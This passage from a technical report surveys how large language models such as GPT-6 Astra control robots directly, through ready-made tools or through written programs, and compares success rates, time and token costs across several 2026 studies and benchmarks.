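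Depth readings help more on some tasks than on others. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports 2,100 episodes with Astra on the RoboDojo benchmark, using the same starting scenes. Adding depth raised success only from 51.6% to 52.4% overall, but from 37.3% to 41.0% on tasks that need precision. In tests by Huang and colleagues on a real two-armed robot, Astra picked up and stacked blocks without depth but repeatedly missed its grasps on a towel and a garment. With noisy depth readings, it folded both in half.

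Image quality also matters, but much more for some models than others. When Huang and colleagues dropped camera frames, blocked part of the lens or added noise, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell from 96 to 18 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 97 to 76.

A sharp image helps only if it shows the place where the task succeeds or fails. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report from the Chinese company SenseTime and its partners, describes Astra trying to put a flower into a vase. With one arm, the only close view came from the wrist camera of the hand holding the stem. That view did not include the mouth of the vase, and the flower ended up beside the vase. With two arms, Astra pointed the free arm's wrist camera at the mouth of the vase and then inserted the flower. People who record demonstrations watch the scene directly, so they rarely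 move a robot's camera like this, and policies trained on their recordings have little chance to learn it.

The robot can also send touch readings to the model. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026), Astra received these readings and guidance drawn from expert demonstrations. It succeeded in 93.8% of episodes across five tasks, close to the 96.2% for the best trained policy.

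### How much movement to request at once

Show-Harness uses a much simpler set of commands than GPT-Policy. The model never writes a coordinate. It chooses from a short list of named steps, such as a small move in one direction, a small rotation, or opening the gripper, and a program written for each robot turns the name into motion:

new position = old position + step size × direction

The step is 4 centimetres while the target is out of the wrist camera's view and 2 centimetres once it is visible. The same program blocks any step that would leave the permitted workspace or go below the table height. Each new robot needs a new version of this program, but the model's commands stay the same. For stacking blocks and inserting pegs, Chen and colleagues cut the step to 1 centimetre without changing anything else, and success rose from 60% to 82%.

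The commands' names mattered less than a written explanation of what each command does. Gemini did nearly as well with arbitrary symbols and a description of their effects as it did with ordinary names. With symbols and no description, it had to work out the effects by trying the commands. It identified fewer than a quarter of the effects correctly and completed 1 episode in 20.

At the other extreme, in *RoboICL* (2026), Astra writes the motion as a table of numbers, with one row for every control step. The robot runs these steps at 25 Hz, so one second of motion takes 25 rows.

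Larger requests save calls, but the robot moves for longer on old information. Two studies suggest letting the model decide how much to request. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini succeeded in 96% of episodes when it could group several steps while the gripper was far from the target. Forcing it to group steps all the time reduced calls but cut success to 74%. The SenseTime report gives similar results for Astra on RoboDojo, which is much harder:

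| What Astra sends per decision | Success | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| One gripper pose | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
| Always four gripper poses | 11.4% | 0.4 million |
| One to four poses, as Astra chooses | 20.0% | 1.1 million |
| One move given as a direction and distance | 18.1% | 1.9 million |
| Joint angles | 9.7% | 1.1 million |

The last row conflicts with the test by Wu and colleagues described earlier, in which joint angles did about as well as poses. In a third test, by Huang and colleagues, the model completed 8 of 10 tasks with joint angles and 9 of 10 with poses, but episodes averaged 20 minutes with joint angles and 32 with poses. Gripper poses look like the safer default, but the gap seems to depend on the harness, and all three groups used the same model.

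### A block in a bowl

In September 2026 Robocurve, a group that tests language models on robots, tested GPT-6 Astra on a real task like the block-and-bowl example at the start of this report. Astra put the block into the bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, averaging 2.5 minutes and about 2,100 output tokens. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 75% and nearly 100%. The token count is surprisingly low. If Astra had used seven replies, as in the invented run, it would have written about 300 tokens in each, roughly a quarter of what the six models in RoboClock wrote per answer.

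Output tokens are also only a small part of what a model processes, because every call resends the earlier conversation. In the SenseTime report's own runs, about 98% of Astra's tokens were input that the provider had already stored from previous calls. Providers charge less for these tokens, but a long episode can still contain millions of them.

*RoboColosseum* (2026), a different benchmark from RoboColiseum, describes two limits that Robocurve's agent software placed on the model in its November tests. The prompt gives the model a fixed number of calls for the whole trial, which discourages tiny corrections. The robot moves to each target at a fixed fraction of its joint speed, which makes collisions less violent and adds little time when the robot spends most of the trial waiting.

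*RoboColosseum* also tells the model to trust any comments the operator types during a run. An operator's hints can affect the result, so readers need to know whether the operator gave any when they interpret a success rate from such a set-up. The model's own statement that it has finished never counts as success.

### Showing the model how

Demonstrations are optional under direct control, but they can help a great deal. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on real robots in September 2026, with and without demonstrations in its prompt, using three trials per condition.

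| Task | What Astra was shown | Successes | Decisions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red towel | Nothing | 0 of 3 | 96 | 24.6 |
| | Video of a person | 2 of 3 | 77 | 18.9 |
| Pick up a notebook | Nothing | 0 of 3 | 94 | 24.6 |
| | Video of a person | 2 of 3 | 67 | 16.1 |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | Nothing | 0 of 3 | 71 | 16.1 |
| | Video of a robot | 2 of 3 | 74 | 15.2 |
| | Video and recorded robot motions | 3 of 3 | 55 | 17.9 |

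A video of a human hand contains no robot commands, so Astra must have learned something more general from it, such as where to grip a flat notebook. Recordings of the robot's motion add detail that a few video frames leave out. For the bottle, Astra received 13 frames but 205 motion samples, and its arm postures then matched the demonstration more closely.

The hardest task was to pull out a plug and put it back into the socket. Astra failed every time when it had no demonstration or only a video. With both video and recorded motions, it succeeded in two of three trials according to the paper's table, but in none according to the text. The text also says recorded motions gave the best result on this task, which fits the table better.

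Astra sometimes found solutions that nobody had shown it. Asked to put a lemon on a pink plate that it could not see, it lifted a towel, found the plate underneath and placed the lemon on it. In other runs, the robot's two arms repeatedly collided with each other because the software checked each arm's path separately. Cheng and colleagues want a safety layer that can stop a motion without the model's involvement.

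In the towel trials, each decision took about 15 seconds on average, including the motion. At that speed, shortening an episode by 20 decisions saves five minutes, so a demonstration can be worth recording even for a task the model might manage without one.

### Direct control against code on one robot

Comparisons between programs and direct control usually involve different robots, tasks or models. In October 2026, Toropov avoided part of that problem by testing several methods on the same two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells data for training AI. In the easy test, the robot had to put the only object on the table into the only container. In the hard test, there were three objects and two containers, and the instruction specified which object went where. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

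| Method | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Program pipeline that GPT-6 Astra wrote | 60% | 30% |
| Direct control by GPT-6 Astra | not given | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra choosing ready-made motions from text descriptions | 25% | not given |

This is a small trial by a company on its own equipment, but the gap between 18 and 6 successes on the same 20 scenes is too large to attribute to chance.

The pipeline used a vision network called SAM 3 to outline the named object, built a three-dimensional model of the scene and planned the arm's path. It was good at finding the right object, and Toropov considers this easier to do with such a pipeline than by training a VLA. Most of its failures happened because the code needed a rule for every kind of object and nobody had foreseen them all. It failed almost every time on clamps. When the model controls the arm directly, it can choose a grip for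 the object in front of it and look at the result, so it needs no rule for clamps.

Choosing from ready-made motions did worst, even though it is closer to direct control because the model still makes decisions during the task. A fixed set of motions can't be adjusted to an awkward object, and a text description probably leaves out details of shape and position that a picture would show. Jev, a classifier model that Toropov also tried in this role, scored zero.

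The real-robot tests by Chen and colleagues in September point the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled an arm through Show-Harness, without demonstrations or practice, and placed five kinds of object on a plate or in a bowl. It succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes, compared with 57 for RATS and 44 for CaP-X, two systems in which a model writes code. The gap depended on the object. With a banana, the two code-writing systems succeeded 16 and 15 times out of 20, and Show-Harness 16 times. With a small chess piece, they succeeded 8 and 4 times, while Show-Harness succeeded every time. Chen and colleagues ran the competing systems themselves and had tuned their own system, which may exaggerate the difference.

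Code is still a reasonable choice for a task that stays the same. Toropov reports that one engineer can now build such a pipeline in a couple of evenings, which used to take several engineers months.

### High scores and very long episodes

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested how well Astra could do if cost and time were almost no concern. Its October 2026 tests covered 12 benchmarks, and Astra had two kinds of help on nearly all of them. First, it studied the demonstrations that researchers normally use to train policies and wrote itself a package of notes, reference motions and small programs, which stayed fixed during testing. Second, each episode could run for up to ten times the usual number of steps.

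With this help, Astra succeeded in more than 95% of episodes on the LIBERO benchmarks and on SIMPLE, a set of humanoid tasks, and in 81.9% on RoboDojo. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, because Astra could often see that an attempt had failed and try something else. With neither demonstrations nor extra steps, direct control scored only 15.6% on RoboDojo in the same report's tests of action formats, so much of Astra's success depended on that help.

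Demonstrations helped much less with tasks they didn't cover. Of RoboDojo's five groups, Astra was least successful on the open-ended one, where it had to rely on notes from the other four.

Episodes took a long time to run. On LIBERO-Long++, which Astra had nearly solved, each one took almost an hour and about a million tokens, which cost roughly $1 by the report's rule of thumb. On another LIBERO benchmark with longer tasks, an episode took nearly two hours and nine million tokens. On RoboDojo with the extra steps, episodes averaged more than three hours. Even with the standard limits, the robot's commanded motion on RoboDojo lasted between 8 and 76 seconds, while the computing took 55 minutes on average, or roughly 40 to 400 times as long. The simulator pauses during the computing, so nothing falls over and no liquid spills.

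More steps help only if the mistake can be undone. In one episode the robot knocked over a cup, set it upright and went on pouring, but the spilled liquid had already made success impossible. Astra could also misjudge whether it had finished. In a mug-hanging task, it concluded that a mug was hanging because the handle and peg overlapped in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table.

The same report then tried Astra on eight real robots, normally with a limit of 60 minutes and without demonstrations. People gave the model written information it needed, such as joint limits and camera positions, and on some robots also suggested where to grip. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm, succeeded in 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on one mobile robot, and never inserted a plug in 11 attempts on three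 robots. With a pair of robot hands, it failed all three attempts to grasp a toy. After a person wrote grasping routines for it, it succeeded in all three attempts.

Repeated attempts also strain real machines. A finger motor reached 62 °C during one series of grasps, and an overheating torso ended both runs in which a wheeled robot was collecting flowers. When the gripper pressed against the table during cloth folding, the arm's protective stop usually ended the trial, and Astra could not restart the arm.

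In a simulated kitchen that kept running while Astra thought, the model watched an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds too late and the egg burned. In another run, Astra opened a refrigerator to put away milk, started carrying fruit to the table, and left the door open for nearly eight minutes.

### Will general models replace trained policies?

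Astra's results have started an argument among people who train robots. Williams (2026) interviewed several of them for *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* in the weeks after the model's September release. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks it is "totally possible" for one large model to both reason well and produce good robot actions. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue for the same direction in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*. Their agent had no task-specific training, and it issued motion commands and wrote programs during the task. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight real-robot task configurations, some with fast motions or soft materials.

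Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over everything. He thinks it is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes, and is far too large to run on a robot, which would still need its own small model in case the internet connection fails. Haoxiang You of Yale says Astra has shocked people but is currently not very useful.

Scores on RoboColiseum provide some support for both sides. Huang and colleagues compared four general models with the trained policies on its leaderboard in October. The general models had no demonstrations, practice or extra task instructions, and tried each case once. Scores range from 0 to 100, with credit for completed parts of a task.

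| Model | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (trained policy) | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (trained policy) | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
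| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 |

Overall, the best general models nearly matched the best trained policies. The general models were better at working out what the instruction meant and where things should go, but much worse at pouring, scooping, inserting and using two arms. Argon's scores may be somewhat low because it ran with less reasoning effort than the others.

The disagreement partly depends on why the general models are bad at manipulation. Huang and colleagues blame most of the failures on not knowing how to handle particular objects. When they told Astra to grip a pot by its handles, it held the pot more steadily. If missing knowledge is the main problem, advice, demonstrations or a better model may solve it, and the results with videos in GPT-Policy support this view. But the 11 failed plug insertions happened despite human-written guidance on the robots,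 and all four models failed to stack bowls because they repeatedly missed the rim. Such contact needs small, fast corrections, which a model can't make just by knowing where to grip.

Some researchers combine the two kinds of model. In the SenseTime report, a π0.5 trained on RoboDojo succeeded in 6.9% of episodes alone, and Astra alone succeeded in 15.6%. When Astra only set goals and π0.5 carried them out unchecked, the success rate was 5.8%, no better than π0.5 alone. When Astra reviewed four proposed movements at a time and could change or reject them, the rate rose to 25.8%, using about as many tokens as Astra alone. Adding demonstrations raised it to 54.2%, using nearly seven times as many tokens. A similar system in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) followed π0.5 in 85.6% of its control steps, and Astra supplied or corrected the other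 14.4%.

Shen's objection about size may be easier to answer than his objection about speed. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-2B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, to choose the same named steps. They used 164 demonstrations, some of which came from a large model controlling the robot. The small model succeeded in 86 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 for Gemini and 39 for π0.5, which was trained on the same demonstrations. The small model is therefore also a trained policy, but it needed only a few hours of computing beyond its general training. On tasks with a rolling tennis ball, some smaller versions did better than larger ones, because correcting the movement in time mattered more than precision.

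## Letting the model choose the next program while the robot works

Under direct control, a model spends much of an episode making decisions that code could make. Once it has identified the block and the bowl, the approach, grasp, lift, transfer and retreat are much the same every time. Under tool-by-tool control, a ready-made program carries out these movements, and the model chooses what to do next when the program ends.

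In September 2026, Ge and colleagues tested this arrangement against both alternatives. Their system, URAI (Universal Robot-Agent Interface), splits the work between two agents. A programming agent, mostly Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, writes the tools beforehand while a person guides it in ordinary language. An execution agent, which can be a different model, then uses the finished tools on new scenes but can't read or change their code. The thirteen tools include pick-and-place, pouring, pushing a button and placing an object on a pad.

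### One call from start to finish

Suppose the task is again to put a red block in a bowl. In URAI, a pick-and-place call goes through these steps:

1. The model asks for an observation. In simulation it gets one picture from above the table, one from each wrist camera, the state of both arms, and an identifier for this observation.
2. The model chooses a pixel on the block and a pixel in the bowl, and sends both with the identifier and the tool's other arguments. The software refuses the call if the identifier is more than 120 seconds old or the robot has moved since.
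3. Software uses the depth readings to convert each pixel into a point in space.
4. The tool plans every stage of the motion before the arm moves, and the software checks the path against the robot's limits and known obstacles. If a stage is impossible, the reply names the stage and the reason. The model can also ask for a dry run, which returns the plan without any motion.
5. The arm carries out the whole plan without another model call. On the real robot, local software sends new joint positions about 50 times a second, and the gripper closes until it meets resistance.
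6. The reply lists the stages the tool completed. It doesn't say whether the block is in the bowl, so the model has to look again, and the old identifier has expired.

The conversion in step 3 is ordinary camera geometry. Measured from the camera's central axis,

sideways distance = depth × (pixel column − centre column) ÷ focal length in pixels

With an assumed focal length of 600 pixels and a table 0.8 metres away, each pixel covers about 1.3 millimetres. If the model clicks ten pixels off, the gripper goes 1.3 centimetres off, which may be close enough to grasp a block but not a shirt sleeve. Each click always gives a point on a visible surface, so URAI has to set the height of the path through the air separately.

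A tool's path also includes speeds and gripper events. The time each piece takes is its length divided by the requested speed, so a 30-centimetre transfer at 15 centimetres per second takes 2 seconds and about 100 sets of joint positions. In an ordinary placement, the gripper opens only after the arm arrives. For a throw, the software times the release for a point on the path, allowing for the gripper's measured delay.

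### Five tasks and three interfaces

Ge and colleagues chose five tasks from RoboDojo: pouring liquid into a cup, pouring seven balls into a vase, folding a shirt, stacking three blocks, and swapping two blocks using an empty mat, pressing a button after each of the three moves. Four models attempted each task in the same five scenes. The models sent fingertip positions, orientations and gripper openings under direct control, in the same simulator. They had no demonstrations and started each episode in a fresh session, but the programming agent had developed the tools through trial runs.

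GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also had a third condition. The model could look at the scene, measure depths and try dry runs, and then had to write one program that called the same tools and ran without the model.

| Model | Direct control | Program written in advance | Tool-by-tool control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16% | 24% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 24% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16% | not tested | 52% |
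| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8% | not tested | 48% |
| All four | 18.0% | | 53.0% |

Each percentage for a single model rests on 25 episodes, so pairing the episodes by model, task and scene gives a stronger comparison. In 40 of the 100 pairs, only tool-by-tool control succeeded, and in 5, only direct control did. If the interface made no difference and the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 13 million tries. The true probability is higher because the pairs share the same 25 scenes.

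The block swap accounts for much of the gap. Tool-by-tool control solved it in 19 of 20 episodes and direct control in none. Ge and colleagues point out that the tools for this task already included a procedure for placing a block on a mat, so the models received knowledge of how to do the task as well as longer motions. Without the swap, tool-by-tool control succeeded in 42.5% of episodes and direct control in 22.5%. Only tool-by-tool control succeeded in 21 of the paired episodes, and only direct control in 5.

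Converting the published rates back into episodes shows how uneven the gain is.

| Task | Direct control, four models | Tool-by-tool, four models | Program in advance, Astra and Opus | Tool-by-tool, Astra and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid | 2 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pour balls | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Swap blocks | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
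| Fold a shirt | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Stack blocks | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The two interfaces each succeeded in 16 of 40 episodes on folding and stacking combined, so the entire advantage came from pouring and swapping. For pouring balls, the models first used the general pouring tool. Opus 5.5 then wrote a special tool for balls using separate practice scenes, and the researchers reran the episodes. The gap between 53% and 18% therefore doesn't reflect the effect of longer motions alone.

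The comparison with programs is cleaner because both sides had the same tools. Programs written in advance succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes (24%), while the same two models succeeded in 28 of 50 (56%) when they decided what to do after each call. In 17 pairs of episodes, only the model deciding after each call succeeded, and in one pair only the program did. Without the swap task, the programs succeeded in 11 of 40 episodes and the models deciding after each call in 19. Only the model succeeded in eight of those pairs, and only the program in none. Astra and Opus had also succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes under direct control, so on this set of tasks the tools improved the overall success rate only when the model could look between calls.

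A long chain of steps makes this worse for a program. Swapping takes three moves and three button presses. If each step worked 85% of the time, all six would work in 38% of episodes. Retrying each failed step once would raise that to 87%. A retry requires noticing the failure, and the tools' replies don't show whether a block landed on its mat.

The programs were also held back by two restrictions that don't always apply to program control. They could take new readings and branch on depth, but they couldn't call any other model, including the vision networks that generated programs normally use to find objects. The author also couldn't run a program, see it fail and revise it, as the agents behind successful frozen programs do. The 24% is therefore the result for a program written once, without test runs, for a single scene.

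### Where the time goes

Tool-by-tool control made three of the four models 1.3 to 1.5 times faster and cut their output tokens by at least a third. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 5% less time and used about 9% fewer tokens. The averages below include failed episodes. "Thinking" is all time outside robot and observation commands, so it includes some software overhead.

| Model and interface | Minutes | Motion calls | Moving | Observing | Thinking |
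|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | 13.8 | 21.0 | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tools | 9.4 | 5.6 | 47% | 21% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, direct | 17.4 | 21.8 | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, tools | 13.4 | 3.5 | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, direct | 25.0 | 22.8 | 34% | 16% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, tools | 17.4 | 4.3 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct | 21.4 | 25.6 | 40% | 26% | 34% |
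| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tools | 20.2 | 10.0 | 31% | 34% | 36% |

Episodes didn't shorten in proportion to the drop in calls, partly because each tool call lasts 29 to 72 seconds, compared with about 20 for a direct command. The models also thought longer per call. Astra's thinking time per motion call rose by a factor of 2.6, from 13 seconds under direct control to 34 with tools, but it made 3.8 times fewer calls, so its total thinking time fell. DeepSeek made 2.6 times fewer calls and thought three times longer about each, so its total rose from 441 to 509 seconds.

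Observing also took a larger share with tools, roughly double for Opus and Fable. This is plausibly because a single wrong pixel now spoils a minute of motion, which makes it worth checking depths first.

Writing a program in advance was the quickest option for Astra, at 7.0 minutes per episode. It took 15.1 minutes for Opus, longer than deciding call by call, even though the model was not running while the program ran.

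### Block into bowl, and a script that came back

Ge and colleagues also ran URAI with Astra on a real two-armed AgileX robot. It unscrewed a bottle cap in all three trials, taking 5.1 minutes on average. It also played three games of tic-tac-toe against a person and lost none, at 5.0 minutes per game. Published runs of the same model under direct control took 17.9 and 13.6 minutes, respectively. In ten trials each of four other tasks, Astra served hot dogs and poured blocks from a cup every time, folded a shirt in 8 trials, and tossed all six blocks into a bowl in 7.

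The block-and-bowl task succeeded in all three trials, taking an average of 61 seconds and 443 output tokens. Robocurve's run under direct control took 2.5 minutes and 2,100 tokens. The averages cover both the first trial, in which Astra wrote a script for the task, and the other two, in which it reused that script with a block of a different colour each time.

| Trial | Seconds | Output tokens |
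|---|---|---|
| 1, writing the script | 71.2 | 731 |
| 2, reusing it | 51.5 | 182 |
| 3, reusing it | 61.2 | 417 |

Even a system designed to return control after every motion shifted towards program control once the task repeated. The token savings are clear, but the two later trials are not independent tests of a fresh model.

The speed comparisons with published runs are also rough, because those runs used other robots, and Robocurve capped its arms at 25% of their speed while URAI's ran at full speed. The clock for the first bottle-cap trial started only after diagnosis and repair. Nobody measured the time and tokens spent writing the tools, or the hours a person spent steering the agent. If that work had taken eight hours and each block run saved a minute and a half, it would take 320 runs to make up the time. In the simulated tests, five episodes per model and task are too few to rank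 models on any single task.

### Why code and tool calls tied in another test

*ALRM*, from January 2026, seems to contradict these results. It compared code with tool calls for ten models, all released in 2025 or earlier, on 54 instructions, such as putting the sourest and the biggest fruit in the bin. Partly solved tasks received half marks.

| Model | Code: score | Code: seconds | Tool calls: score | Tool calls: seconds |
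|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 92.6% | 33 | 93.5% | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 90.7% | 146 | 85.2% | 114 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.3% | 70 | 85.2% | 162 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1% | 53 | 87.0% | 117 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 84.3% | 25 | 14.8% | 161 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 20 | 3.7% | 36 |

Among the large models, only Gemini gained much from tool calls. Opus completely solved 47 instructions with them and 46 without. Tool calls usually took longer.

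Part of the contradiction comes from how the papers name their methods. In both of ALRM's modes, a planner model breaks the instruction into subtasks such as "pick the lemon and place it in the trash", reads the outcome of each, and chooses the next. The modes differ only inside a subtask, where the model either writes a few lines of code or calls functions such as `compute_grasp` and `pick` one at a time. ALRM's code mode therefore returns control to a model after each complete motion, much as URAI does. ALRM has no equivalent of Ge and colleagues' program condition, in which no model checks progress until the end.

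ALRM's tests also left little that could go wrong between steps. To save time, they ran in a simplified environment that returned placeholder positions and counted every movement as successful if its parameters had the right format. Three language models then judged the sequence of actions against a reference solution. No block could slip, so the controlling model had no slipped blocks to find when it checked again. Task length therefore matters little in these tests, whereas any of the six steps in URAI's block swap could fail.

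The feedback a model gets after a motion probably matters as much as getting control back. In Toropov's real-robot test, Astra chose ready-made motions from text descriptions and did worse than a program. URAI's models had pictures and could measure the depth at any pixel. Feedback is the most likely explanation for the difference, but it is untested because no study here varied the feedback while keeping the tools fixed.

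The quality of the tools also limits how often a model can succeed, and this limit can be measured by letting a person use them. A human operator who used the same tools by clicking pixels in URAI's graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 simulated episodes, while the best model succeeded in 15. Most of the models' failures therefore came from how they used the tools.

In the shirt-folding task, the first pick-and-place tool rejected every click on the fabric because it classified the shirt as a large rigid object. The programming agent revised the tool seven times, adding a way to pinch sheets, coordinated motion of both arms, and a release height that accounts for layers already folded. A person using the final version folded the shirt in 4 of 5 scenes, while the four models together succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts in the same scenes and 2 of 20 in five new ones. Astra and Opus mostly failed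 because they aimed the first pinch at the very tip of the sleeve, where the fingers closed without gripping any fabric.

Small models have a more basic difficulty with this style of control. In ALRM, Falcon-H1-7B wrote usable code but did poorly when it had to make several tool calls in a row, each depending on the last. Mistral-7B often wrote out the whole plan and final answer instead of taking a single action, which caused failures in both the code and tool-calling modes. A robot that has to run its model locally may therefore do better with code, unless the model is trained for tool use.

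### Writing the tools during the task

In Agent as Policy, published in September 2026, Jia and colleagues gave the model no ready-made pick-and-place tool. The interface provides camera images, depth, the robot's state, and commands for a gripper pose, joint angles or a gripper opening. The agent uses these to write and revise its own programs during the task. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) notes that most systems fix the control approach in advance and that Agent as Policy is one of two that let the agent choose.

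The programs mostly measure things. In one run, the agent was holding a pin and needed to know how it sat in the fingers. It wrote a script that fitted a plane to the depth image of the pin's head, estimated where the tip must be, and calculated a corrected target for the gripper, which the next command used. When the arm's reported position was slightly off target, the agent adjusted it and continued the insertion. The hole was only about 1.5 millimetres wider than the pin, or about 0.7 millimetres on each side.

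In a 48.6-minute assembly run, planning and reasoning took 68.2% of the time and robot motion 23.5%. Jia and colleagues therefore built a faster version. The agent submits a short sequence of measurements, arm movements and gripper commands together, and software checks each step before starting the next. If a depth reading is missing or the arm ends up somewhere unexpected, the sequence stops and the agent gets current observations. Stored measurements are cancelled when contact with an object may have made them wrong.

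All results below come from Astra on a real arm. It had no demonstrations of robot motion, but for the assembly task it had a video of a person doing it. Times and costs cover successful trials only.

| Task | Original | Minutes | Cost | Accelerated | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37.2 | $16.62 | 5 of 5 | 7.6 | $3.82 |
| Build a pyramid of six blocks | 10 of 10 | 21.6 | $11.69 | 5 of 5 | 10.0 | $4.19 |
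| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 20.6 | $9.92 | 5 of 5 | 6.6 | $2.82 |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 37.9 | $21.07 | 5 of 5 | 17.1 | $7.52 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11.1 | $8.24 | 4 of 5 | 3.6 | $1.69 |

Grouping the steps cut the time by more than half on every task with no visible loss of success, though five trials are too few to rule out a moderate loss. The checks between steps probably prevented one, since forced grouping without such checks had lowered success in the Show-Harness tests with Gemini. Folding a towel with two arms remained slow and difficult. It took 50.8 minutes and $24.14 when the agent could fold one end after the other, and the agent succeeded only 3 times in 5 when both ends had to move together.

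Jia and colleagues also tested two systems that prepare their programs beforehand, ASPIRE and Graph-as-Policy, with the same model on the same arm. After practice in simulation and repairs on the real robot, ASPIRE's frozen programs succeeded in 70 of 75 simulated trials but only 3 of 25 real ones. Graph-as-Policy never completed a real trial, while Agent as Policy succeeded in 23 of 25. When ASPIRE's program for assembling two pairs worked, it took 2.9 minutes, compared with 9.2 for Agent as Policy. On the pyramid, ASPIRE's program worked once in ten attempts after about $78 of preparation. At that success rate it saves an average of $1.17 per run, so the savings would cover the preparation cost after 67 runs. Jia and colleagues adapted the rival systems to their own robot, and someone who knew those systems better might have got better results from them.

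The agent's recoveries look different from the retries an engineer would write into a program. In one assembly, a tube fell over whenever the gripper let go. The agent started gripping the tube at a 15-degree tilt, set it down upright with the wrist close to the table, and drew the fingers back to see whether it stayed up. It then enlarged a camera image to line up the pin and lowered the pin a little at a time.

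Notes from earlier runs helped somewhat. Over five runs of the pyramid task, the agent saved grasp settings, corrections and programs to files. Trials with the last version of these files were 17.8% shorter than trials without any. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, had solved the two-pair assembly in one of five trials. With Astra's notes, it succeeded more often, and its successful runs were about a third shorter.

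The choice of model mattered more than the reasoning effort. On the two-pair assembly, Astra succeeded in all five trials at low, medium and high effort, in 9 to 10 minutes each time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also succeeded every time but took 14 and 22 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Luna never succeeded.

A smaller model can learn to choose the next program, which is relevant to the problem ALRM found. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose weights can be downloaded, solved 0.8% of tasks on the simulated benchmark VLA-Arena. After training on 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra, none of them on the test tasks, it solved 57.5%, compared with 70.6% for Astra. It was then a trained policy, but it still worked by writing programs and calling the robot's functions.

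### A humanoid with five skills

The same division of labour can work across a whole room. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra directly calls five skills (navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, and pick from a drawer), without the trained VLA that many humanoid systems put between the reasoning model and the controller that moves the body.

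雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, a Chinese trade-press report from September 2026, describes the calls Astra makes. To pick something up, Astra gives one point in the current image and says which hand to use. To walk, it gives a destination on a map and a point to face. To place an object, it gives the hand, a release position relative to the robot's torso, and how far above the surface to let go.

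Much more happens inside a HomeBody pick than inside a URAI tool. One network outlines the object, another estimates depth from the two lenses of the head camera, and software calculates a grasp and checks the arm's whole path for collisions. While the arm moves, the software tracks the object in new images and corrects the approach, because a humanoid's body and head shift as it leans towards a table. If the hand closes on nothing, the skill tries another grasp or a different standing position, up to a fixed number of times, and reports the reason for failure to Astra only after those attempts run out. Arm and hand commands go out at 250 Hz and whole-body commands at 50 Hz, so Astra's pauses of several seconds fall between skills, when the robot is standing.

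Because the robot walks around, the object Astra needs is often out of view. Before the tasks, the robot explored the kitchen and recorded images, laser scans and its own positions. Astra used these to build a simulated copy of the room, and software aligned the real laser map with the copy, which linked each stored image to a place in the room. When someone asked for forgotten medicine, Astra found the right drawer from an earlier image and sent the robot there.

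Huh and colleagues demonstrated the robot doing two jobs: tidying away coffee bags and spoiled cartons, and fetching the medicine. Their project page gives no success rates. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) notes that the videos are heavily sped up and that the work takes a long time. The clip of the robot reaching into a drawer plays at up to 14 times real speed.

In November, *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) gave Astra a similar role on another G1. Astra points to a destination on an overhead map, a planner computes a path around obstacles, and a controller follows it. In the demonstration, the robot walked from a corridor to a bed, then to a fruit-and-vegetable area, and returned to the same bed after someone switched off some of the lights.

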